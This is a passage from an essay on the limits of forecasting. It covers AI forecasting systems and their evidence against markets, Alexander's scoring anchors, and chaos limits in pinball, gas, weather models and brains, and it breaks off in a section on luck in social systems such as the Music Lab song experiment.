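For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, how likely it was that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch uses a scaffold, a program that makes a language model search, split up questions and combine several forecasts. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave a probability of 7%. A rival AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

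No person could read 212 sources in five minutes, but reading them led to about the same answer as the human's. Either there was little more to know, or all three had missed the same things. Reading more probably helps most when it corrects a mistake about the present, and may add very little once a forecaster has the main facts right. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an edited interview, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says that research and reasoning about the present are more than 80% of the work. His company's first systems often got basic facts wrong about events such as the war in Ukraine.

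An AI's advantage in updating is easier to see, because it could check each question every hour, while the superforecasters made a new forecast on each one about once every 13 days. Frequent updating would help most after a shock. Sotala notes that superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but that they can forecast what follows, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

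An AI can also answer the same question many times and average the results. Suppose each run is typically 10 percentage points away from the best probability. If the runs' errors were independent, averaging 25 of them would reduce the typical error to 2 points, and the avoidable part of the Brier score would fall from 0.01 to 0.0004. But runs of the same model share training data and ways of reasoning. If half of the squared error is common to every run, averaging cannot reduce the typical error below about 7 points.

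Covering thousands of questions might improve accuracy as well as convenience, because the answers can inform each other. For example, a forecast of oil prices bears on a forecast of Saudi policy, and if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong. FutureSearch is building a store of linked forecasts on this principle, and Schwarz reports promising early results.

He also describes how it can fail. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, he combined 33 smaller forecasts to predict what would happen next. Nearly all of them were based on the assumption that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz says he may just have been unlucky, but he suspects that all his scenarios shared the same mistake.

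Practice is probably the advantage people can least hope to match. The Good Judgment Project asked 199 questions in its first two years. Chandak and colleagues took about 248,000 news articles, had one language model write up to three questions from each, and had another reject or repair the bad ones, which left 52,183 questions with known answers. Someone who answered ten a day would need 14 years to finish.

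One of their sample questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model whose training data stop before the event has to forecast it, and the researchers can check the answer at once. During training, they rewarded the model for both correct answers and well-judged probabilities. They avoided yes/no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right, so training would often reward the bad reasoning.

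After this practice, a fairly small model was about as accurate and well calibrated as much larger commercial ones on events from May to August 2025. Practice helps, but the model was compared with other AIs, so we can't tell from this result whether practice can make a model much better than the best human forecasters. Chandak and colleagues write that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, and that nobody yet knows where that limit is.

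Practice on the recent past may also stop helping if the world changes enough. Schwarz says one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch on ordinary near-term questions, but to have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI, where past examples would be a poor guide. Schwarz doubts this edge would last, but he admits that it is hard to test.

### Patterns that people might not recognize

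The advantages described so far would let AI do what good forecasters do, but more thoroughly. In the interview with The Transcript Desk, Schwarz says that reality contains a lot of detail beyond human understanding, and that more intelligent systems will also find patterns in it that people cannot see. He does not think everything is predictable, and says chaos would stop even a god from forecasting the exact weather in one cubic meter of air three weeks ahead.

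Schwarz says that human superforecasters tend to disagree with him. They think their methods are already close to the best possible and that any improvement would be tiny. He puts this down to their understanding only human intelligence. He also says that he has no way to prove his view, and he runs a company that sells AI forecasts. (Superforecasters who sell their own forecasts have the opposite interest.)

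His view leads him to predict that, in the year after the interview (held around July 2026), AI forecasts will become more accurate in ways that people increasingly fail to understand. He expects a model to give five dense paragraphs and a surprising conclusion that makes little sense to the reader but turns out to be right. If AI forecasts improve while the reasoning behind them stays at the level of a good human on a good day, that would count against his view.

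The mistakes he describes in recent models are more ordinary. When FutureSearch compared its best system with a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, the agent often misread people's motives. For example, when asked whether a bill would pass, it might miss that the president needed the bill to save face before a conference, which a human expert would notice. Correcting such errors would bring AI up to the level of the best people, but it would not show that AI could forecast much better than they do.

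Alexander is optimistic for a different reason, because he thinks some questions may depend much more on understanding than on luck. His example in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who deeply understood AI would know whether the technology could get that far, and someone who deeply understood economics would know whether cheap AI labor would replace human workers or make them more useful. He thinks a genius at both could know almost everything there is to know about the answer. This is probably too strong, since wars and new laws could also decide the outcome. But experts disagree widely about this question, and much of their disagreement is about how AI and the economy work, which a better thinker could in principle settle.

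Tournaments also don't test the ability to think up questions. Alexander points out that a better forecaster might notice the risk of something like the coronavirus pandemic before anyone had thought to ask about it. Chandak and colleagues similarly note that people often fail to list scientific breakthroughs and political shocks among the possibilities. An AI could be much better than people at identifying such possibilities but only slightly better at forecasting a fixed list of yes/no questions.

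### Alexander's scale and his three anchors

Alexander tries to put a number on how far the best possible AI could get. He starts from a Metaculus leaderboard that compares forecasters using the difference between their log scores on the same questions. For two forecasters on one question, the *head-to-head score* is

100 × ln(probability A gave to what happened / probability B gave to it).

The leaderboard gives the model GPT-4o a score of zero and scores every other forecaster relative to it. Alexander adds more reference points to the scale, some of them guesses.

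| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Says 50% on every yes/no question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI without a scaffold | 20 |
| Average of a crowd | 25 |
| Best AI with a scaffold | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Certain and right every time | 100 |

Irreducible error puts the accuracy ceiling below 100. Alexander estimates where it lies using three "anchors", past improvements that might indicate how far AI could go beyond the best humans.

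His first anchor is the sports and film study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in which markets had 3% to 6% less error than simple models. He calculates that AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best humans by the same margin.

The second anchor is Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters who use good tools and consistently beat ordinary superforecasters. Based on the team's own account of its record, Alexander gives it a score of 50, which is 15 points above the professionals. An AI that beat Samotsvety by another 15 points would score 65.

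His third anchor is chess. When a computer first beat the world champion, in 1997, giving the human a one-pawn advantage was enough to reverse the result. Today's programs can give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three, which he estimates is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals as the equivalent gap in forecasting, and arrives at "around 85". (Three times 15 is 45, which would take AI from Samotsvety's 50 to 95, so he must have rounded down somewhere.)

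These anchors are part of the reason for his 70-30 odds in favor of AI going far beyond the best humans.

### How much weight the anchors can bear

Two of the three anchors depend on Samotsvety's score. Alexander says in a footnote that the team's page is partly an advertisement, because the team chose which of its objective numbers to report. A reviewer told him that in messier conditions the score would be nearer 40. The team's lead over the professionals would then be 5 points instead of 15. The second anchor would fall from 65 to 45, and the third, calculated the same way, would fall to 55.

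Samotsvety may still be the most relevant of the three, because it involves people forecasting much the same kinds of events. If a larger pool of forecasters and better tools produced a team that reliably beats ordinary superforecasters, the ordinary ones were not at the limit of accuracy. But this is only one improvement, and it gives no reason to expect the next to be as large.

Chess is a much weaker comparison. Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every losing move is an avoidable error. A forecaster faces both hidden information and chance. Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess programs can practice by playing millions of games against themselves. He replied that he was asking how close humans are to perfect play, not how easy it is to train a machine. His reply answers the objection about practice but doesn't address luck. Even if people were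 as far from perfect reasoning in forecasting as they are in chess, perfect reasoning might improve their scores only a little. Poker would be a closer comparison, since it rewards skill but a good player can still lose through bad luck.

The sports anchor has the opposite problem, because it comes from events that involve a lot of luck. It also measures a market's gain over a crude formula, and there is no particular reason to expect a superintelligence's gain over a good human team to be the same size. Alexander himself says that AI could be much better or much worse than these past improvements.

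He also reports that AI has been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best systems would rise from his estimate of 31 in July 2026 to 56 in late 2028. But a steady rise does not show where it will stop, because it would look the same now whether the ceiling was 40 or 80.

### What a few percentage points are worth

To make his scores easier to picture, Alexander estimates what AIs with different scores would forecast when a prediction market is at 50% and the event ends up happening. On average, an AI with a score of 56 would give the event a 54% chance, one with 65 would give it 56%, and one with 85 would give it 62%. These differences from the market look small because they are averages, and individual forecasts can be further from 50%.

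Consider many questions that the market prices at 50%, half of which turn out "yes". A calibrated forecaster gives them various probabilities p, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of v. The events that happen come more often from those she thought likely, so her average probability for them is

(average of p²) / (average of p) = (0.25 + v) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2v.

Because she is calibrated, her expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is

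0.5 − (0.25 + v) = 0.25 − v.

An average of 54% therefore means v is 0.02 and her Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. The square root of 0.02 is about 0.14, so she typically forecasts 64% or 36%. She often disagrees with the market by 14 percentage points, and her probabilities are right. The average is only 54% because 36% of the events she thinks unlikely happen anyway.

Betting gives another way to value this. A contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar is a bet at even odds. Under a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, a bettor with probability p of winning such a bet should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her wealth to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. At 64%, she stakes 28%, and the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth is

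0.64 × ln(1.28) + 0.36 × ln(0.72) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% per bet. The table gives the same calculation for all three estimates, assuming that her forecasts are always equally far from 50%.

| Average probability for events that happen | Typical forecast | Brier score | Kelly stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 | 28% | 4% |
| 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 | 35% | 6% |
| 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 | 49% | 13% |

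The calculation also shows that Alexander's percentages do not fit his scores. Against a market at 50%, the growth in log wealth equals the forecaster's average head-to-head score divided by 100, so the forecaster in the first row leads the market by about 4 points. Alexander places the market's traders between the professionals and Samotsvety, at roughly 42, and his first AI at 56, a lead of 14 points. A calibrated forecaster with that lead would assign an average probability of about 63% to events that happen, not Alexander's 54%. For the AI with a score of 85, the average would be about 86%, not 62%.

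For the first anchor, the percentage is probably a better guide than the scale. Lowering the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 lowers the root mean squared error by 4%, which is within the 3% to 6% range that Alexander started from. On yes/no questions, a correct forecast made with certainty scores only 69 points more than a 50% guess (100 × ln(2)), but Alexander puts them 120 points apart. Metaculus also asks for numerical forecasts, and its *Scores FAQ* explains that the log score for these has no maximum in theory, so one fixed score for perfection makes little sense.

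A 4% gain per bet, if a bettor could repeat it, would turn $35 into $2 million in about 270 bets. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had made that profit on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits. Large bets also move the price, and costs matter more when the edge is small. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices raise the cost of a contract from 50 to 52 cents, growth falls from 4% to 3% per bet.

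Trading profits are not good evidence of better forecasting. According to Schwarz, most AIs that make money on Polymarket do it by exploiting differences between prices, earning the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, or reacting to news before others do.

Comparing forecasts directly with market prices is a better test. *The Copier Line* does this for 527 entries on ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Of these, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for testing so many. The superforecasters' median and one AI system, Cassi, beat the price by about 0.02 when tested individually. That is close to the smallest edge in Alexander's estimates, but the evidence is too weak to rule out luck.

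## How chaos limits prediction, and over what times

Alexander's anchors are guesses by analogy, but we can calculate how far ahead the best forecast could reach for some chaotic physical systems. In these systems, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system does not give an approximate forecast for long, even if exact knowledge of the present would give an exact forecast. Heninger and Johnson, researchers at AI Impacts, were replying to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object.

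### Why better measurement buys so little time

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount d. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly

d × e^(Lt),

where L, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Her forecast is useful until the error reaches D, the largest she can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the horizon:

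T = (1/L) × ln(D/d).

If errors double every day, a starting error of a thousandth of D lets her predict about ten days ahead. To predict twenty days ahead, she needs a starting error of about a millionth of D, and for thirty days, about a billionth. Each additional ten days requires measurements about a thousand times more precise.

L is a property of the system, so better reasoning does not change it. A smarter forecaster can predict further ahead by correcting mistakes in her equations, because those mistakes add errors that grow in the same way as measurement errors. Once the equations are right, she can extend her forecasts only by measuring the system more accurately.

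### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a numerical example with a flat, frictionless table and three round bumpers. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap g between bumpers is 5 centimeters. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces perfectly.

Picture two possible paths that run side by side toward a bumper, a tiny distance d apart. Because the bumper is curved, they meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, and reflection doubles it, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next bumper, the distance between them is at least

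(2g/R) × d = (2 × 5/2) × d = 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. At a factor of five, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, grows to half a centimeter after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimeters after 12. The error is then larger than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that should have hit the middle might miss. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of one centimeter, the horizon is ln(10⁸)/ln(5), or 11.4 bounces. Making the initial measurement a million times more precise would extend the horizon by only 8.6 bounces.

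Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict about three, so a machine with atomic precision could predict four times as many. All of that gain would come from better instruments, because the geometry is simple enough for a person to do.

He stops at the width of an atom because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. For something as heavy as a pinball, this is too pessimistic. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a meter per second, the principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ meters at the first bounce, ten million times smaller than an atom. The horizon is then about 21 bounces, so assuming ten million times more precision doesn't even double it, and prediction still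 has a limit. Heat may be a better reason for stopping at the width of an atom, since the atoms in the ball and the bumpers are always jiggling.

### Gas molecules and billiard balls

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, recounts a more extreme calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. If a forecaster knew everything about a box of gas except the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe, she could no longer predict the molecules' paths after about 50 collisions. A course note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory cites a textbook exercise by the astrophysicist T. Padmanabhan that puts the figure at about 60.

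The pinball formula shows why so few collisions are enough. A molecule in ordinary air is about 0.4 nanometers wide and travels about 70 nanometers between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error by roughly 2 × 70/0.4, or 350. Fifty collisions, which take less than a hundred-millionth of a second, multiply it by about 10¹²⁷.

For billiards, Berry found that the gravity of people standing near the table makes the balls' motion uncertain after six or seven collisions. A rough check gives a similar answer. A 70-kilogram person a meter away shifts a ball by about two billionths of a meter in one second. If each collision multiplies that shift by 15, the error after six collisions is about 2.6 centimeters, nearly the radius of a ball.

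A forecaster could account for the people's gravity by weighing them and tracking where they stand. She could not do this for everything in the universe that pulls on a gas. Nothing travels faster than light, so information about a distant electron's latest movement cannot reach her before the effect of its gravity does. Berry's billiard figure is therefore a limit for a forecaster who ignores her surroundings, while his gas figure is close to a limit for any forecaster.

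### The argument that no intelligence could do better

Heninger and Johnson make a general argument from examples like these. They define a superintelligence as something that has unlimited thinking ability, memory and computing power but must obey the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty about every atom, and no measurement can remove it. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it affects things large enough to see, and from then on even a superintelligence can only give probabilities.

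The argument holds only if no forecaster can eliminate quantum uncertainty, and in standard quantum mechanics none can. Heninger adds that a full quantum calculation of the pinball would not help, because it describes a wave that spreads at the same rate as the classical error. After 12 bounces the wave is several centimeters wide, and a bounce or two later it covers the whole machine. Some physicists believe that every outcome then happens, each in its own branch of the universe. On this view the process is deterministic, but a forecaster still can't predict which branch she will find herself in.

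Heninger mostly passes over a technical difficulty that Berry (2001) discusses in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*. A perfectly isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic in the usual sense, because quantum effects eventually suppress the chaos. This would undermine the argument if pinballs were isolated, but air molecules and light constantly strike any large object, and these disturbances are enough to keep its motion chaotic.

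The premise most open to doubt is that errors keep growing all the way from the scale of atoms to whatever is being forecast. In pinball they do, because nothing in the game corrects them. Many other systems have a stable level in between, where small disturbances cancel out. For example, a computer chip contains huge numbers of jittering electrons, yet it gives the same answer each time because its designers made each switch insensitive to small variations in voltage.

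Where the premises hold, I expect few physicists would dispute that some forecasts are impossible. But this does not show that humans are near the limit of what can be predicted. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting. Although the investigation was meant to find limits, it calls Barak and Edelman's claim unlikely because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

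### Where the two-week limit on weather comes from

Weather is the most carefully measured chaotic system. Forecasts of its large-scale pattern are now useful for nine or ten days. After that, a forecaster does about as well by looking up what is normal for the place and season.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement could not extend the range of weather forecasts forever, although the simple formula suggests that it could, slowly. The atmosphere contains movements of many sizes, and small ones change much faster than large ones. A thunderstorm can form and collapse in an afternoon, while a high-pressure system may last a week. Errors in small features therefore grow faster, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast range by less than the one before.

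Suppose an error in features 500 kilometers across takes one day to spread to features twice as wide. Turbulence theory suggests that each smaller step takes about 0.63 times as long. An error that starts in a tiny eddy then needs

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7 days

to reach the 1,000-kilometer scale, however tiny the eddy was. (The one day is made up, but any other starting figure gives a finite total too.) This is what meteorologists usually mean by the butterfly effect. It is a stronger limit than the one in pinball, because it would apply even if a forecaster could measure as finely as she liked without ever being perfect.

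*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, June 2026) describes how this seems to happen in the real atmosphere. Tiny errors grow first in storm clouds, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has the clouds in the wrong places. Waves in the air spread the errors outward. The errors then grow more slowly through larger and larger weather systems, until after about two weeks they affect the whole planet.

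The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. This extrapolation from one doubling time did not by itself show that there was a fixed limit, because under the same simple formula, halving the starting error would have added another five days. Lorenz reached a similar number with a simplified model of turbulence, but he later acknowledged that it left out processes that matter in real weather.

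Newer simulations have mostly given slightly longer times. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study that found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig got 12 to 13 days from ICON, a physics-based German weather model. The figures differ partly because researchers define a useless forecast differently. Selz and Craig count a forecast as useless once the energy of the differences between runs reaches 25% of its eventual maximum, a threshold they call arbitrary.

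All these figures come from simulations, because nobody can observe the limit directly. Selz and Craig (2023) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that observing it would require a second Earth, identical except for one tiny disturbance. Researchers instead run a weather model twice from almost the same state and assume that the real atmosphere would behave like the model.

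Today's forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurements improve forecasts by roughly as much as the simple formula predicts. A superintelligence with many more sensors could therefore probably forecast the daily weather several days further ahead than anyone does now, but the simulations imply that gaining several more days after that would be much harder.

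### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. It takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Repeating this step extends the forecast.

The researchers tested whether a better starting state would keep the forecasts accurate for longer. They ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had happened. Then they calculated how each number in the starting snapshots had contributed to the error, changed all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. After up to 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued adjusting.

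They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than the originals, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. By a common standard, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere.

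Reeves used next month's weather as an example of something nobody can forecast. It would be a weaker example if the real atmosphere were this predictable. But the method finds its starting states by using the weather it is forecasting, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such states in advance. When they added the average of all their adjustments to every starting state, instead of tailoring each one to the weather that followed, the error fell by only 1% to 2%.

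The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check, the same starting states were given to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a different design. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the gap comes from converting the data, since Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and takes only one of the two snapshots. Still, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

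A bigger problem is that these AI models do not seem to have a butterfly effect. In a 2023 study, Selz and Craig shrank the starting errors to a thousandth of today's level in both Pangu-Weather and ICON. In ICON the errors grew extremely fast for the first few hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew at about the same slow rate as large errors do, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, forecasts could reach any distance into the future, given small enough starting errors.

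In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Rounding errors caused GraphCast's apparent prediction limit of about 15 to 17 days. Two other models' apparent limits disappeared when the models ran on a different kind of processor.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, but suggest that small-scale errors may hardly affect large weather systems in reality, in which case the AI models are right to leave them out. They also doubt that the adjustments merely exploit quirks of the network, partly because a starting state has to be very precise to match 56 snapshots of weather in a row. This argument is reasonable, but the weather at one hour is much like the weather six hours later, so the snapshots provide much weaker evidence than 56 independent tests would.

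The best evidence on this disagreement comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested AIs on a system whose true behavior is known. The system was Lorenz's toy atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system in which errors grew at about one-eighth of the true rate. An AI that saw all the variables at short intervals got the rate about right, but its forecasts of the slow variables were roughly seven times worse.

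Real weather models showed a similar pattern. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version's errors grew rapidly, much like ICON's, and its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backward, which worked for 6.5 days. This should be nearly impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states.

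These results suggest that GraphCast's atmosphere is smoother than the real one. A starting state that leads to the right weather for a month in GraphCast might fail much sooner in reality, so the 33-day result is weak evidence that the limit is 33 days. It is still some evidence, because the adjusted forecasts did match real weather, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics model. Running the adjusted states in a physics model would be a useful next test. For now, the best estimate of the limit for day-by-day weather seems to be two weeks or slightly more, though the upper end is quite uncertain.

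Estimates of such limits can be too pessimistic. One older estimate held that forecasting weather from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, because it assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today. The AI models that now rival the best physics models use a better method and learned from about 40 years of records.

### Chaos in brains

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about people. If chaos in human brains amplifies atomic-scale differences until they change what people decide, then even a superintelligence with a perfect brain scanner may be unable to predict some decisions.

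AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence, which is strongest for small groups of cells. Single neurons from sea slugs and lobsters can behave chaotically. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A flashing light can also make the retina respond chaotically. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. As the rate rises past 9, the response repeats only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic.

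The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is much less clear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals from a healthy brain are chaos or just noise. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help brains estimate probabilities. This would explain why evolution kept the chaos, but the analysis does not show how much of it there is.

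Nobody has shown that errors keep growing at every scale from atoms to decisions. If groups of neurons average out the random motion of their molecules, quantum uncertainty never reaches a person's behavior, and chaos at larger scales amplifies only differences that a scanner might in principle measure. AI Impacts thinks it likely that errors do grow across all these scales in at least some parts of the brain some of the time.

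AI Impacts says on its page about safety arguments that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This seems too short, because it treats the time errors take to grow by a fixed factor as the whole period over which prediction is possible. At the rate seen in seizures, a copy accurate to one part in a million would match the original until its error had doubled about 20 times, which would take 6 to 10 seconds. This is still far shorter than the months over which people forecast politics.

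The table applies the same calculation to other systems. Weather is missing because the simple formula fails there once errors are small.

| System | Growth of errors | Extra horizon from measuring a million times better |
|---|---|---|
| Air molecules | about 350-fold per collision | 2.4 collisions |
| Pinball | 5-fold per bounce | 8.6 bounces |
| Guinea pig neurons | double in 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
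| Brain in a seizure | double in 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| Rock in the Earth's mantle | 2.7-fold in 100,000 years or more | 1.4 million years or more |

The slow churning of the mantle, in the last row, is chaotic, but forecast errors grow so slowly that this chaos does not limit forecasts over a human lifetime. The churning drives volcanoes and earthquakes, but earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring what is happening inside a fault.

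### Averages and details

A person's behavior can be predictable even when the firing of each neuron is not. A commuter's brain never repeats the same pattern of firing, yet she catches the same train each morning. This is because many different patterns lead to the same action, and because she corrects for delays, for example by hurrying when she oversleeps.

No one can predict which gas molecule will strike a window at noon, but the pressure on the glass is easy to predict because it averages over an enormous number of collisions. PPPL's note makes the same point about weather. Butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, but they can change whether it rains on the 28th or the 30th, or whether the month has six days of rain or seven.

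Averages are stable when the small causes behind them are independent. If a million voters each decided by tossing a coin, the total for one candidate would typically differ from half a million by about 500 votes, or 0.05 percentage points. Real voters watch the same news, so a scandal can move many of them in the same direction, and adding more voters does not cancel out that shift.

Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the averages become unpredictable. In the first, a system has several quite different patterns of behavior, and tiny differences at the start decide which one it settles into. Traffic on a busy highway might be an example, since the average speed depends on whether a jam forms, and one driver braking too hard may be enough to cause a jam. In the second, the pattern itself keeps changing unpredictably.

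Whether chaos matters depends on the exact question. The number of hurricanes that will form in the Atlantic next year depends partly on averages, such as how warm the ocean will be. Whether one will hit Miami on 10 September depends on details that nobody could know in January. AI models have recently improved hurricane forecasts a few days ahead, but that does not make those details knowable in January. A single bounce of the ball can decide a football game, whereas a film's opening-weekend revenue adds up the choices of a very large number of people, which may be one reason Goel and colleagues could forecast it fairly well from two numbers.

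The wording of a question can also make its answer depend on small details. If a party is likely to win about 58% of the vote, small surprises will not change who wins. If it is likely to win about 50.01%, they might, even though its vote share is just as easy to forecast. Deadlines have the same effect. A government that is slowly losing support may be almost certain to fall within two years, but the month it falls depends on who quarrels with whom.

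The weather's chaos can affect human events even if brains add none of their own. If there had been a storm on the day of the stabbing that settled the tournament question about the South and East China Seas, the fishing boat might have stayed in port. No forecaster could have known that day's weather when the question opened about three months earlier, because three months is well beyond even the 33 days that Vonich and Hakim found with hindsight. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the crew and the coast guard would still have had to give a probability. If the question had instead asked how many violent clashes there would be over the next ten years, one day's storm would hardly have mattered, and the forecaster could have learned much more from how often the coast guard boarded boats and how crews usually reacted.

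## How much of what happens in societies is luck

Chance mostly cancels out when a million people decide independently. But people also copy each other, which can make a little early luck grow. The most direct way to measure this luck is to run the same piece of history several times and compare the outcomes, as researchers have done for a small market in pop songs.

### One market in eight worlds

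*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most of these people came from a site for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

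If a song's success depended only on its appeal, it would do about equally well in every world. To measure how much success varied, the researchers calculated each song's share of downloads in each world and averaged the differences between all pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 8% of the downloads in three worlds would score (3 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4 percentage points. No two groups of people choose exactly the same songs, so the researchers also calculated this score for random halves of the group that could not see download counts.

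The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them at random in a grid. This made the download counts harder to ignore, and the results became more unequal and less predictable. Appeal still mattered. The songs that did best without download counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could get almost any result.

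An urn shows how copying can produce such differences even if no song is better than another. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same color. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles down, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The early draws account for most of the luck. If a forecaster counts the balls after n draws, the squared error of the forecast is 2/(n + 2) of what it was at the start, so 100 draws remove 98% of it.

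How accurate a forecast can be therefore depends heavily on when it is made. A song's success is much easier to predict after the first few hundred downloads than before its release, because much of the luck has already played out. This may help explain why Goel and colleagues could forecast film openings so well from data for the week before, when much of the early luck was over.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has", but their experiment only shows a limit for forecasters who know the songs and the audience in general. Each world had different visitors, who arrived in a different order. A forecaster who knew that the first ten visitors to one world all loved the same band could have guessed that its song would take the lead there. Nobody had this information, and it would have been very hard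 to get.

### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, turn the distinction between skill and luck into a formula. By skill they mean everything lasting that contributes to success, such as the quality of a song or the popularity of the person who shares it. Luck is whatever still varies among things with equal skill:

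F = (average variance in success among things with equal skill) / (total variance in success) = 1 − R².

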